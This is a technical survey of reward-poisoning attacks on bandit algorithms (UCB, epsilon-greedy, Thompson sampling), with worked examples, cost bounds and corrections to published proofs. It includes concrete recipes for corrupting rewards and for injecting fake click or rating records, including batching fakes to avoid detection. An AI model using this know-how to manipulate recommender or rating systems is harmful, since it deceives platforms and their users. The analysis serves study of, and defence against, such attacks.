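In this example, the attacker targets the two arms above with Δ₀ = 0.1 and an error probability of δ = 0.05, and for simplicity every true reward equals its mean. UCB pulls each arm once and receives 0.5 from the target and 0.9 from the rival. In round 3 it pulls the rival again. Since β(1) is 0.31, the attacker has to lower the rival's average to 0.5 − 2 × 0.31 − 0.1 = −0.22. The rival's two true rewards add up to 1.8, so the attacker subtracts 1.8 + 2 × 0.22, or about 2.25, and the learner receives −1.35 instead of 0.9.

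UCB then does not pull the rival again until about round 130,000. By then the target's average is very reliable, β is close to zero, and the condition only requires the rival to be about 0.1 below the target. The attacker can leave the next two rewards unaltered. After that he takes about 0.5 off each, and UCB pulls the rival some 90 times in quick succession before the rival's bonus has shrunk enough. By round ten million UCB has pulled the rival about 140 times, and the attacker has changed the rewards by about 70 in total. This is about the same total as for an oracle attacker with a margin of 0.1, although this attacker knows neither mean.

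### Why the condition works

The term 2β(N) allows for a later fall in the target's average. As long as the honest averages stay within their radii, the target's average is at most β(N) above its true mean when the attacker acts and, since β shrinks with more pulls, at most β(N) below it later. It can therefore fall by at most 2β(N), so the rival's average stays at least Δ₀ below the target's until UCB next pulls the rival.

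For that next pull, the rival's bonus has to exceed Δ₀, and this requires

3σ√(log t / Nᵢ) > Δ₀, or Nᵢ < 9σ² log t / Δ₀².

Jun and colleagues prove that UCB pulls each rival at most 2 + 9σ² log T / Δ₀² times, where the 2 accounts for the first, unaltered pull and the pull in progress. With Δ₀ = σ and T = 10 million, the bound is 147 pulls.

The cost follows from the same condition. Averaged over all pulls of rival i, the change is the rival's true average minus the target's, plus 2β(N) + Δ₀. The first difference is at most the gap plus β(Nᵢ) + β(N), and the target has at least as many pulls as the rival, so the total change to rival i is at most

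Nᵢ × (gap + Δ₀ + 4β(Nᵢ)).

For the example this comes to about 100, compared with the 70 estimated above.

Δ₀ sets a fixed distance between the rival and the target, whereas ACE has no such distance. The proof for UCB therefore works without assuming that the learner's regret guarantee still holds when rewards drift.

### Choosing Δ₀

A larger Δ₀ lowers the cost, as a larger margin does for the oracle attack, until Δ₀ reaches about 3σ√(log T). Beyond that point the pull bound is already below 3, and a larger value only wastes effort. If Δ₀ is a fixed multiple of σ, the cost is of order log T for each rival. If the attacker knows T, he can set Δ₀ to a multiple of σ√(log T), and the total cost falls to

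Ô(Kσ√(log T)),

where the hat means that the formula leaves out factors of order log log T. The gaps are missing from this expression because their contribution no longer grows with T. The attacker pays each gap only about twice, however long the run. An oracle attacker who tunes his margin to T reaches the same order.

In the example with Δ₀ = 1.20, the attacker lowers the rival's second reward by about 4.5, and UCB would not return to the rival for 10³² rounds. The reduction is larger than the 1.9 in the one-pull attack, partly because the attacker left the first reward unchanged and now has to compensate for it.

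The simulations used two arms with Gaussian rewards, ten million rounds and 100 trials per setting. With σ fixed at 0.1, the cost fell as Δ₀ rose. With Δ₀ fixed at 0.1, the cost eventually grew almost in proportion to log t, as the bound predicts. In all settings, the cost rose sharply near the beginning and slowly afterwards. The early rise occurs because β(1) is large, so the attacker's first change to the rewards is much bigger than Δ₀ alone would require, as the worked example shows.

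In the run where UCB pulled the target in all but 2 rounds, the effect of that first push evidently lasted to the end. By the arithmetic above, this requires a Δ₀ of about 0.25 or more at σ = 0.1, or an unusually low first reward from the target. Without the attack, UCB pulled the target 156 times, close to the 145 that 9σ² log T / gap² gives for a gap equal to σ.

### A push that grows with each pull

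Jun and colleagues left open whether an attacker who doesn't know T can also get below log T. A fixed Δ₀ is too small for a long enough run, and a Δ₀ chosen for a very long run is wasteful in a short one. Zuo solves this by making the push larger every time UCB comes back. When UCB pulls a rival for the n-th time, the attacker makes sure that

(rival's average) ≤ (target's average) − 2β(N) − 3σθⁿ,

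with θ = 1.1. As before, UCB can return only if the rival's bonus exceeds the distance that the attacker has guaranteed, so

3σ√(log t / n) > 3σθⁿ.

The √n only helps the attacker, so we can drop it, which leaves the requirement θⁿ < √(log t). UCB therefore pulls each rival at most log_θ √(log t) times, rounded up. For T = 10 million, √(log T) is 4.01 and the bound is 15 pulls, compared with 147 for the attack of Jun and colleagues with Δ₀ = σ. The number of pulls grows only as log log T.

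The last push is at most θ times as large as necessary, or 3θσ√(log T). Each rival therefore adds an amount of order σ√(log T) plus its gap to the total cost, again ignoring log log T factors. This bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ for all run lengths at once, so the attacker can start without knowing when the run will end.

The 2024 version of Zuo's paper, *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses*, replaces 1.1 with e, about 2.72. The pull bound becomes ½ log log T, rounded up, which is 2 for ten million rounds. Under this bound, a third pull can come only after about 5 × 10²³ rounds, so in practice the limit is two.

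The attacks compare as follows in the example with means of 0.9 and 0.5, based on estimates that again take every true reward to equal its mean.

| Attack | Most pulls of the rival (proven) | Highest cost (proven) | Estimated pulls | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jun and colleagues, Δ₀ = 0.1 | 147 | 100 | 140 | 70 |
| Jun and colleagues, Δ₀ = 1.20 (needs T) | 3 | 7.4 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Zuo, θ = 1.1 | 15 | 33 | 6 | 5.6 |
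| Zuo, θ = e | 2 | 9.4 | 1 | 1.8 |

In the last row, the attacker changes one reward from 0.9 to about −0.94, and UCB would not pull the rival arm again for about ten billion rounds. This attacker does as well as the one who knew T in advance.

Zuo tested the version with θ = e on two Gaussian arms over a million rounds, with the attack of Jun and colleagues as a baseline. UCB pulled the rival at most twice in any trial. Some of the average costs were:

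| σ | Gap | Jun and colleagues | Zuo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 23.6 | 1.3 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 129.4 | 2.4 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 247.3 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 241.7 | 15.9 |
| 2 | 1 | 367.6 | 30.7 |

The baseline looks weaker here than it has to be. At σ = 0.1 its costs almost exactly match those of 118 pulls of the rival with Δ₀ = σ, so the comparison seems to use a small, fixed Δ₀. With the Δ₀ that Jun and colleagues recommend for a known T, their attack should cost about 5.5 in the second row, roughly twice Zuo's 2.4 instead of fifty times.

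Zuo reports that the results fit the bound of order σ√(log T) plus the gap. The costs rise with σ and the gap as the bound predicts, but all the runs have the same length, so they can't show how the cost grows with T. The costs are also close to the cost of altering a single reward, gap + 3eσ + 2β(1), which doesn't depend on T.

### What the attacker has to know about the learner

The formulas for both attacks contain averages, pull counts and σ, but not the learner's index. The attacker uses knowledge of UCB only to choose the size of the push, and a wrong guess does limited harm to the attack if he keeps watching. If the learner doubles its bonus to 6σ√(log t / N) and the attacker doesn't notice, the pull bound for a fixed Δ₀ quadruples but still grows as log T. With Zuo's growing push and θ = e, the rival gets at most one more pull. The one-pull attack would fail under the same change,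 because UCB would return to the rival after about 500 rounds, receive uncorrupted rewards of 0.9 and soon settle on the right arm.

Both attacks also require the attacker to report very low rewards. Someone tampering with clicks or star ratings can't report −0.94, so he has to let UCB pull the rival more often. Zeng and colleagues (2025) attack UCB by inserting only fake records with permitted values, and their attack cost is of order log T for each rival. Rangi and colleagues' result for bounded rewards rules out any attack cost of smaller order.

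### Why no attack on UCB costs less than √(log T)

The one-pull attack suggests the lower bound. UCB has to pull every arm once, and cancelling the gap and the bonus takes the least corruption when the rival arm has been pulled only that once.

Zuo turns this into a theorem for two arms with Gaussian rewards. If T is large enough and the attacker changes the rewards by less than

gap + 0.22σ√(log T) − 1

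in total, then with probability 0.9 UCB pulls the better arm more than T/26 times, and the attack fails. The proof supposes that UCB pulled the rival N₁ times, with N₁ no more than T/26, and looks at the last round t in which it pulled the target.

1. The target has at least 25 times as many pulls as the rival, so round t lies in the second half of the run and the target's bonus is at most a fifth of the rival's.
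2. UCB chose the target in round t, so the target's index was at least as high as the rival's.
3. On honest rewards, the rival's index would have been higher by the gap plus most of its bonus, apart from noise in the two averages. The proof puts this difference at no less than gap + 0.22σ√(log t / N₁).
4. A total change of C can close a difference of at most C/N₁, whether the attacker lowers the rival or raises the target, because the target has more pulls and its average is harder to move.
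5. So C is at least N₁ × gap + 0.22σ√(N₁ log t). The smallest possible value of N₁ is 1, which gives gap + 0.22σ√(log t).

The third step has an arithmetic error. A fifth of the rival's bonus is 0.6σ√(log t / N₁), but the proof subtracts only 0.2σ√(log t / N₁). Replacing T/26 with T/226 makes the argument work as written, since the target's bonus is then at most a fifteenth of the rival's. This weakens the threshold for a failed attack but doesn't change the order √(log T).

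The theorem describes how the minimum attack cost grows, but gives little guidance on actual amounts. For a gap of 0.4 and σ = 0.1, the −1 at the end makes the formula negative for any run of realistic length. Step 5 gives a more useful lower bound of about 0.49 for ten million rounds. The smallest attack above has a cost of 1.8, which is larger by a factor of nearly four. Most of that factor comes from the proof's allowance for noise, which reduces the 3 in UCB's bonus to 0.22.

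The lower bound holds even for an attacker who knows T. Zuo points out that the log log T factor in the upper bound may therefore come from the attacker not knowing T.

### Why ε-greedy costs more

Jun and colleagues also attack ε-greedy, and the method is simpler. When the learner pulls a rival, the attacker makes the smallest reduction that gives

(rival's average) ≤ (target's average) − 2β(N).

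There is no Δ₀, because an ε-greedy learner that isn't exploring compares only the arms' averages. The target just needs the highest one. The same reasoning about β shows that the target has the highest average after each round, so the learner pulls it whenever it isn't exploring.

What he can't do is stop the exploration. With εₜ = cK/t, the learner pulls each rival about c log T times at random, and each of those pulls brings in an honest reward that the attacker has to offset. The total cost is

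Ô((sum of the gaps) × log T + σK√(log T)).

A single large change to one reward doesn't get around this, because the honest rewards from the random pulls dilute it. If the gap is 0.4 and the attacker subtracts 10 from the rival's first reward and nothing afterwards, the rival's average is back level with the target's after 25 pulls of the rival.

Jun and colleagues tested the formula on two arms over 100,000 rounds with εₜ = 1/t, averaging the results over 1,000 trials. The cost rose in proportion to log t, and more steeply for larger gaps. They then fixed the gap at 1, varied σ, and plotted the logarithm of the cost against log log T. Under the formula, the slope should be ½ where the noise term dominates and 1 where the gap term does. All the slopes eventually approached 1, but took longer when σ was larger.

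Zuo proves the matching lower bound by looking at the last round in which the learner exploited and chose the target. By then the learner has pulled the rival at random at least ½c log T times, and the rival's altered average is still below the target's. The attacker must have made up the gap over all those pulls, except for the part due to noise, which in long runs is at most two thirds. The attack cost is therefore at least c × gap × log T / 6. If it is lower, then with probability at least 0.8 the learner pulls the better arm more than T/4 times. The arithmetic of averages applies to runs of any length, but the proof needs very long runs when the exploration rate is low. One condition is that the expected number of random pulls per arm is at least 59, which for c = 1 means about 10²⁵ rounds.

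With c = 1, a gap of 0.4 and ten million rounds, the random pulls alone cost the attacker about 6.7, from roughly 17 pulls at 0.4 each. Over 10¹⁴ rounds, this doubles to about 13, while the cost of the one-pull attack on UCB rises from 1.6 to 2.1, before any safety allowance. UCB can cost more to attack when the rival is barely better than the target. With a gap of 0.01, the random pulls cost only 0.17, but an attacker facing UCB would still have to cancel a bonus of 1.20.

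In 2020 Zuo concluded that UCB is perhaps the easiest popular algorithm to exploit, compared with randomised ones such as ε-greedy. The 2024 version also finds a cost of order √(log T) for Thompson sampling, which randomises too. So randomising alone doesn't make the attack cost high. The learner also has to explore regardless of the rewards, as ε-greedy does. If its exploration rate never decreased, the number of forced pulls would grow in proportion to T, and so would the cost. The defences in the same paper are based on this idea.

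## How is Thompson sampling attacked?

An attacker can determine which arm UCB pulls next, but can only change the probability that Thompson sampling pulls a given arm. The attacker cannot control the random draws that decide the learner's choice, but these draws centre on each arm's average reward, so every altered reward shifts all later draws for that arm.

In round 25 on the news site, article A had six clicks from ten displays and the target C had one from four, so C's draw had about a 12% chance of beating A's. If the attacker deletes one of A's clicks, that chance rises to 20%. If he deletes all six, A's average falls to 0, but the chance rises only to 80% because ten displays are too few to rule A out.

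Jun and colleagues left Thompson sampling to future work, and Liu and Shroff took it up a year later. They found that the attacker doesn't need to compute exactly the condition he has to meet. This condition is much harder to compute for Bayesian learners (those that keep a probability distribution over the unknown means), which is why, they remarked, such learners might seem more robust.

### Editing a stored batch

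Liu and Shroff's offline attacker edits a stored batch of T records once, before the learner updates. He looks for the changes with the smallest sum of squares that satisfy

P(the learner pulls the target in round T + 1) ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ is the chance of failure he is willing to accept. Counting squares makes it cheapest to spread a change evenly. To lower the average of 100 rewards by 0.1, he can take 0.1 off each, for a sum of squares of 1, or take 10 off a single reward, for a sum of 100.

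For two of the three learners the condition is simple:

- **ε-greedy:** the target's average must exceed every other average by a small margin ξ. The learner then pulls the target unless it explores and lands on another arm. The attacker can't reduce that risk, but he also doesn't need to know the exploration schedule.
- **UCB:** the target's index must exceed every other index by ξ. UCB then pulls the target with certainty.

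Both conditions are linear in the rewards, so the attacker's problem is a quadratic program, which standard software solves quickly. A solution always exists because the attacker can lower the rivals' rewards without limit. Liu and Shroff add that the same method works on many variants of UCB and on learners that try every arm equally often at first, then commit to the one with the best average.

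For Thompson sampling, the exact probability that the target has the highest draw is an integral. For each value x that the target's draw could take, one multiplies together the chances that each rival's draw falls below x, and then averages the result over x. Liu and Shroff replace this with a stricter condition that is easier to handle. The learner misses the target only if at least one rival's draw beats the target's, and the probability of that is at most the sum of the probabilities for the separate rivals. (This step is called the union bound.) The difference between two normal draws is itself normal, so the probability for a single rival i is

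Φ(−leadᵢ / (σ√(1/mᵢ + 1/m_target))),

where leadᵢ is the target's average minus the rival's after the attack, m is an arm's number of pulls in the batch, and Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. The attacker needs these probabilities to add up to no more than δ.

This condition makes the problem convex, meaning any weighted average of two acceptable solutions is also acceptable, so a solver can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally optimal. The problem is convex because Φ curves upwards where its argument is negative, which is where the target leads. Any δ below one half already forces the target to lead every rival.

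With two arms, the union bound is exact. With more, the attacker changes the rewards slightly more than necessary, because the sum double-counts cases where two rivals both beat the target. Liu and Shroff's supplement also has a cruder version that caps each rival's chance of beating the target at δ/(K − 1). The target then needs a separate minimum lead over each rival, and the conditions become linear again.

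### A worked example

Suppose σ = 1 and the batch contains 100 pulls of each of two arms. The rival's average is 0.5 and the target's is 0.2, so without an attack the learner would have about a 1.7% chance of pulling the target in the next round. The attacker accepts δ = 0.05.

A standard normal variable falls below −1.645 with probability 0.05, so the target has to lead by 1.645 × √(1/100 + 1/100) = 0.23. It starts 0.3 behind, so the attacker has to shift the two averages by 0.53 relative to each other. The smallest attack splits this shift equally, taking 0.27 off each of the rival's rewards and adding 0.27 to each of the target's.

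Against ε-greedy or UCB he would need to move each reward by only 0.15, because the two arms have the same number of pulls and therefore the same bonus, and the target just has to edge ahead. The other 0.12 is what the randomness costs him. It doesn't cost much more to be nearly certain:

| Accepted chance of failure | Lead the target needs | Change to each reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.15 |
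| 5% | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| 1% | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| 0.1% | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| One in a million | 0.67 | 0.49 |

A real log would rarely be this balanced, since a good learner pulls the better arm most of the time. When the counts differ, the smallest attack changes each arm's rewards in inverse proportion to its number of pulls. With 990 records of the rival and 10 of the target, the attacker adds about 0.81 to each of the target's rewards and subtracts less than 0.01 from each of the rival's. Raising the target's rewards would require a very large total change from an attacker who acts in every round, but it requires little here because the target has so few records.

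The attack's effect wears off quickly. If the learner keeps the same posteriors for the next 1,000 visitors, it shows the target to about 950 of them. Their unaltered rewards average 0.2 and bring the target's average from 1.0 back down to about 0.21. The next night the attacker has to start again with a target that has 960 records instead of 10. Even if he can edit both days' records, the second attack is about three times as large as the first by Liu and Shroff's measure.

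### A stray factor of σ²

The formula above has σ in the denominator where Liu and Shroff print σ³. The difference arises because the posterior they print is centred on the average divided by σ², while Korda and colleagues, whom they cite for it, centre it on the plain average. The variance is σ²/m in both.

The extra factor probably comes from a change of variable. Korda and colleagues describe a Gaussian arm by its natural parameter, the mean divided by σ². The posterior for that parameter is centred on the average divided by σ², but its variance is 1/(σ²m). Liu and Shroff seem to have combined the centre of one posterior with the variance of the other. Using either posterior consistently gives σ in the formula.

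The two versions agree at σ = 1, which is why the example above uses that value. At σ = 0.1, the value in Liu and Shroff's experiments, their formula gives a lead a hundred times too small. With that lead, a learner with two arms and the standard posterior would pull the target with a probability of about 51% instead of 95%. At σ = 2 the formula gives a lead four times as large as necessary. Correcting the exponent fixes the attack, and the convexity argument holds with either exponent.

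### The offline experiment

Liu and Shroff tested the three attacks on five arms with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.1. The target arm's mean was 0, and they drew the other four means at random between 0 and 1. In each of 1,000 trials, they ran the learner without interference for 1,000 rounds and then poisoned the stored rewards, with δ = 0.05 and ξ = 0.001. They measured the size of the attack as the Euclidean norm of the changes divided by that of the original rewards.

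Every attack succeeded. By this measure, the changes came to less than 10% of the rewards for ε-greedy, less than 2% for UCB and less than 5% for Thompson sampling.

The success rate is less informative than it looks because the solver chose the poisoned data to satisfy the attacker's condition, and Liu and Shroff counted an attack as successful if the data satisfied it. Because of the factor of σ², the condition may also have been too weak for a standard Thompson sampler. Correcting the condition wouldn't require much larger changes to the rewards, though. The target typically starts about 0.8 behind the best arm, and if the learner has pulled it only once, it needs a lead of about 0.2.

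A rough calculation explains the ranking of the three learners. The best of four random means is about 0.8, so the original rewards have a size of about 0.8 × √1,000 = 25. An ε-greedy learner has pulled the target two or three times by round 1,000, mostly at random, and raising those rewards to an average of 0.8 requires a change of about 1.3, or 5% of that size. Thompson sampling has typically pulled the target only once or twice, so the change is smaller. UCB needs the smallest change because its index already includes a bonus for the target's uncertainty. After one pull, that bonus is 0.79 in round 1,000, which puts the target's index almost level with the best arm's.

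This makes UCB the easiest of the three to fool for a single round. However, rewards in this setting are unbounded. In a log of clicks, where each reward is 0 or 1, the attacker couldn't add 0.8 to a zero, and might not be able to raise the target's average far enough if the log held only one or two records of it.

### Attacking in real time

An attacker who intervenes in every round can use methods that aren't specific to Thompson sampling, such as Liu and Shroff's ACE. The observation-free attack also works on it. The 2024 version of Zuo's paper is presented as the first explicit study of attacks on Thompson sampling. That description overlooks the earlier papers on ACE and the observation-free attack, but Zuo's paper contains the attack that needs the least corruption and the first lower bound.

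Zuo's learner gives each arm's posterior a variance of 1/N instead of σ²/N, where N is the number of times the arm has been pulled. It therefore explores as though σ were 1, regardless of how noisy the rewards are, which matters for the comparison with UCB.

The attack has the same form as the one Zuo designed for UCB. When the learner pulls a rival for the n-th time, he makes the smallest reduction that gives

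(rival's average) ≤ (target's average) − 2β(N) − 4eⁿ − √(8 log(π²K/3δ)),

where N is now the target's number of pulls and β is the usual confidence radius. The term 2β(N) again allows for a later fall in the target's average. The other two terms have to cover the luck of the draws, and the constants 4 and 8 follow from how far a draw can stray.

Let ζ(t) = √(2 log(π²Kt²/3δ)). The chance that a given arm's draw in round t lands more than ζ(t)/√N away from its average is at most 6δ/(π²Kt²). As with β, these chances add up to δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ no draw ever strays further than that. (Zuo's lemma has N in place of √N, which Zeng and colleagues (2025) correct. The slip does no harm, because the proof only uses the fact that no draw strays by more than ζ(t).)

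For the learner to pull the rival, its draw must beat the target's. In the worst case the rival's draw is ζ(t) too high and the target's is ζ(t) too low, so a distance of 2ζ(t) between the averages is enough to prevent it. Splitting the square root gives

2ζ(t) ≤ √(8 log(π²K/3δ)) + 4√(log t).

The first part is the fixed term in the attack. The growing term 4eⁿ covers the second part once eⁿ reaches √(log t), which happens when n = ½ log log t. The learner therefore pulls each rival at most ½ log log t times, rounded up, which is the same limit as for UCB. For any run of realistic length, this limit is two pulls.

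With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the total cost is

Ô(K√(log T) + (sum of the gaps) + K(σ + 1)√(log(π²K/3δ))),

and, as with UCB, the attacker doesn't need to know T.

### How much of the push is necessary

In the earlier example, the rival's mean reward is 0.9, the target's is 0.5, σ = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and there are ten million rounds. If the learner pulls the target first and every reward equals its arm's mean, the attacker has to lower the rival's first reward by about 18, from 0.9 to about −17.2, which is 17.7 below the target's average.

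A third of that would do. After one pull the rival's draws have a standard deviation of 1, while the target's soon hardly vary at all. If the rival's average is 5.7 below the target's, its draw wins about once in 200 million rounds, so in a run of ten million the chance of even one unwanted pull is about 5%. This costs 0.4 + 5.7 = 6.1. In general, a single change of about

gap + √(2 log T)

is enough when the attacker knows T.

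If the attacker lowers the rival arm's reward by a smaller amount, the algorithm pulls that arm again sooner and receives an honest reward of 0.9. UCB would pull it again in a round the attacker could predict, but Thompson sampling can pull it in any round. The attacker therefore has to monitor every round, and a single corruption of fixed size can fail by chance.

Zuo repeated the UCB simulations with Thompson sampling, which also never pulled the rival more than twice in a trial. With a gap of 1, the costs for the two learners were:

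| σ | UCB | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 13.9 |
| 1 | 15.9 | 19.7 |
| 2 | 30.7 | 25.0 |

The Thompson sampling figures are lower than the attack above should produce. At σ = 0.1, the attack cost should be about 18.7, but the figure given is 13.9. The figures agree well with the constants in Zuo's proof of the cost bound, where 2.9eⁿ and 2√(log(π²K/3δ)) replace the two terms in the attack. The simulation probably used these smaller constants, which may come from an earlier version of the attack.

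### The lower bound

Zuo also proves that no attack on this learner can do much better than √(log T). The theorem concerns two Gaussian arms and long runs. If the attacker changes the rewards by no more than

gap + 0.1√(log T)

in total, then with probability about 0.8 the learner pulls the better arm more than T/10 times, and the attack fails. The proof follows the better arm, which is the attacker's rival:

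1. Suppose the learner has pulled the rival N times, fewer than the target. A total change of C can shift the averages relative to each other by at most C/N. The rival's true lead is the gap, so its average is behind the target's by at most (C − gap)/N, which is 0.1√(log T)/N.
2. The rival's draws have a standard deviation of 1/√N. Measured in standard deviations, the rival is therefore behind by at most 0.1√(log T).
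3. A normal draw overcomes a deficit of that size with a probability of at least T^(−0.1) once T is large. Between rounds T/5 and T/2 this gives the rival at least T^0.8 pulls.
4. With so many pulls, most of them honest, the attacker's changes hardly affect the rival's average any more. In the second half of the run the rival wins more than 40% of the draws, which is enough for T/10 pulls.

The threshold grows with T because of the third step. If the push is fixed, the rival has a small but fixed chance of winning each round, so it is likely to win at some point in a long enough run. To keep that chance below about 1/T, the push has to grow as √(log T).

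The proof has a small gap because it treats the averages of the honest rewards as equal to the true means. Noise can put the rival further behind than the first step allows for. This seems fixable for moderate σ, with a worse constant.

In the example, the theorem rules out attacks that change the rewards by less than 0.8 in total, while the smallest known successful attack changes them by about 6. The true minimum is probably close to 6. If the learner has already pulled the rival N times, the attacker must lower its rewards by a total of N × gap + √(2N log T) to make another pull unlikely, and both terms are smallest for N = 1. Most of the difference comes from the third step of the proof, which allows a much higher probability of an unwanted pull than an attacker could tolerate.

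### Thompson sampling and UCB as targets

Against either UCB or Thompson sampling, an attacker has to change rewards by a total on the order of √(log T), because both learners allow for uncertainty and the attacker must push the rival arm's average down past that allowance. UCB's allowance is its bonus, and Thompson sampling's is the spread of its draws. For an arm pulled once, UCB's bonus at the end of the run is 3σ√(log T), and the highest of T draws from Zuo's Thompson sampler is likely to be about √(2 log T) above the arm's average.

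Zuo notes that the attack on UCB should have a higher cost than the attack on Thompson sampling as the noise σ grows, and this happens in the simulations. If the attacker uses the smallest sufficient push against each learner, the costs are equal when 3σ = √2, or σ ≈ 0.47. In Zuo's simulations they are equal at about σ = 1.5, because the attack on Thompson sampling has more slack.

This difference depends on the variance that Zuo chose for the posterior. With the standard variance of σ²/N, the furthest likely draw is σ√(2 log T), which is less than half of UCB's bonus whatever σ is. In the example, the necessary change falls from 6.1 to about 1.0, compared with 1.6 for UCB. A Thompson sampler that uses the correct noise level is therefore slightly easier to attack than UCB, and one that overestimates the noise is harder. In Liu and Shroff's simulations at σ = 0.1, ACE also needed smaller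 changes against Thompson sampling than against UCB.

A learner could make itself harder to attack by sampling from a wider distribution than its data justify, but it would pull inferior arms more often when not under attack. A robust version of Thompson sampling from 2024, which *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) uses for comparison, adds a term to the learner's allowance for uncertainty.

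As with UCB, changing one or two rewards by a large amount won't work when the rewards are clicks or star ratings. Zeng and colleagues (2025) extend their fake-record attack from UCB to Thompson sampling.

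## What if the attacker can only add plausible records or act before deployment?

An attacker who can only add plausible records can still make UCB pull a target arm in almost every round, but needs far more fake data than one who can rewrite any reward. An attacker who adds records during the run needs on the order of log T records for each rival arm. If the attacker can only add them before deployment, the number stays at that order when the target's mean reward is well above the lowest possible reward, but grows to about T^(2/3) when the mean is close to that minimum.

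The standard attacks assume that the attacker can intercept every reward and change it by any amount. Zeng and colleagues (2025) object to both assumptions. They add that the standard model underestimates what outsiders can do, because a fake user can rate any restaurant, while the standard attacker can only change the reward of the arm that the learner has just pulled.

### Adding fake records during the run

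In their fake data injection model, the attacker only adds records, each consisting of an arm and a reward within the legal range, such as a one-star rating. The learner treats each fake as an ordinary round, so it updates the arm's average, adds one to the arm's count and advances the round number. Zeng and colleagues measure the attacker's effort by counting the fakes and by adding up how far their rewards lie from the arms' true means. The usual definition of a successful attack applies to the genuine pulls and to both measures of effort.

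Under UCB, adding a fake low reward to a rival arm lowers the arm's average and raises its count, which shrinks its exploration bonus. Altering a genuine reward lowers only the average.

Their basic attack, Simultaneous Injection, uses a parameter δ₀ that sets how far the attacker pushes each rival below the target:

1. The attacker waits until the learner has pulled a rival log T / δ₀² times.
2. He computes a threshold ℓ = (target's average) − 2β(N) − 3σδ₀, where N is the target's number of pulls and β is the confidence radius from the earlier attacks.
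3. He adds enough records with the lowest legal reward, r_min, to bring the rival's average down to ℓ. If the rival has n records with an average of m, this takes n(m − ℓ)/(ℓ − r_min) fakes.

The term 2β(N) again allows for a later fall in the target's average. UCB can return to the rival only if the rival's bonus, 3σ√(log t / n), exceeds 3σδ₀. That requires log t > nδ₀², which cannot happen before round T because n ≥ log T / δ₀².

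Suppose there are ten arms whose rewards are clicks, with σ = 0.5, T = 1,000,000, δ₀ = 0.2 and δ = 0.05. The attacker waits until the rival has been pulled 346 times. If the rival's average is then 0.8 and the target has averaged 0.7 over 1,000 pulls, ℓ is about 0.7 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.2, so the attacker adds 346 × 0.6 / 0.2 = 1,038 fake records with zero reward. If he knew the target's true mean, about 240 would keep the rival's index below 0.7 until the end. He adds the other 800 because he doesn't know that mean and uses a cautious margin.

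The proven number of fakes is of order log T for each rival, but the theorem requires the target's mean to exceed r_min by more than 3β(1) + 3σδ₀. In the example, 3β(1) alone is 5.4, while no click rate can exceed 1, so the theorem covers no system that learns from clicks with σ = 0.5. Zeng and colleagues point out that the attack needs only that ℓ be above r_min by a fixed amount when the attacker acts, and β shrinks as the learner pulls the target.

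The attack can still fail because a good learner rarely pulls a bad target arm. On the news site, UCB shows article C about 194 times in a million rounds. After 194 displays, 2β is 0.40, twice C's click rate, so ℓ is negative and adding zeros can't bring a rival's average down to it. The attack works better when the arms' average rewards are close or when noise makes UCB explore a lot.

The attacker also has to know that the learner runs UCB, how long the run will last, and each arm's current average and count. An outsider with fake accounts can add records to the learner's history but can't read it. Ratings are often public, but click logs usually aren't.

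For Thompson sampling, the attacker replaces 3σδ₀ with an allowance for unlucky draws:

√(2 log(π²K/3δ) + 4nδ₀²) × (1/√n + 1/√N).

Here n is the rival's count before the injection. If the attacker waits for log T / δ₀² pulls, the square root is about 8.3 with a million rounds and ten arms. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, both arms therefore need well over a thousand pulls before the allowance falls below 0.4. This learner, like Zuo's, draws from posteriors with variance 1/N.

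Zeng and colleagues also give a general version of the attack for any learner that pulls an arm at most B more times once its average stays below the best arm's. The attacker adds enough fake records to outweigh B further genuine rewards. This covers ε-greedy, where B is roughly the number of random pulls remaining. The general version requires less knowledge of the learner than an attack designed for UCB, but more fake records.

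All these guarantees assume that the learner's only honest feedback is about the arm it pulled. On a restaurant platform, customers also rate places the platform never recommended to them, and these ratings dilute the fake ones. Zeng and colleagues show that the attack still works if the number of such ratings grows more slowly than T. If they arrive at a constant rate, the attacker may need a number of fake ratings proportional to T.

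### Spreading the fakes out

A thousand one-star reviews in a minute would be easy to spot, so in a second attack, Periodic Bounded Injection, the attacker adds at most f fakes to an arm at a time and waits between batches. He can also mix in better rewards if each fake average stays low enough, but he then needs more records.

The attacker works out how long he can wait between batches from d, the amount by which the rival's average after a batch falls below the target's average minus 2β(N). UCB does not choose the rival until the rival's bonus exceeds d, which takes until about round exp(nd² / 9σ²) if the rival has n records. The attacker chooses an interval short enough for each batch to arrive before then. The proven number of fake records is the same as for a single injection.

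The attacker calculates this interval, so the guarantee does not cover a platform that makes him wait longer. The proof also squares d, which is valid only if d is positive. In the example above, a batch of ten zeros lowers the rival's average from 0.80 to 0.78, which is still above the target's average minus 2β(N), 0.5. The learner may therefore pull the rival again before the second batch.

The simulation does not show this weakness. Zeng and colleagues took the click probabilities for ten arms from MovieLens, chose the least popular film as the target, and used batches of ten. Over a million rounds, both attacks made UCB pull the target in 99.68% of rounds on average, and UCB never pulled a rival again after the attacker first injected fake records for it. The other 0.32% is close to the 9 × 346 = 3,114 pulls that the attacker waits for. Adding the same number of fake records at random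 times gave the target only 0.02% of pulls, presumably because the popular films had too many real records by the time most of the fake ones arrived.

By the attack's formula, no number of zeros is enough if a target with 346 pulls of its own has an average of 0.62 or less. Most raters therefore probably liked the least popular film in this test.

The attack on Thompson sampling did even better, putting 99.99% of pulls on the target after about 18 fakes in total, but it needed implausible records. The test used Gaussian rewards with means from 0.45 to 0.9, and the attacker waited for only 14 pulls of each rival. Two fakes must each be about −18 or lower to outweigh 14 genuine rewards by the required margin. The model allows such values if r_min is low enough.

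### Poisoning the log before deployment

Many systems start with a log of past interactions, which is called a warm start. Zeng and colleagues (2026) give the attacker a single chance to read this log and add legal records to it. The attacker knows the learner's algorithm and the length of the run, and has to control every later round, whereas Liu and Shroff's offline attacker only has to control the next one.

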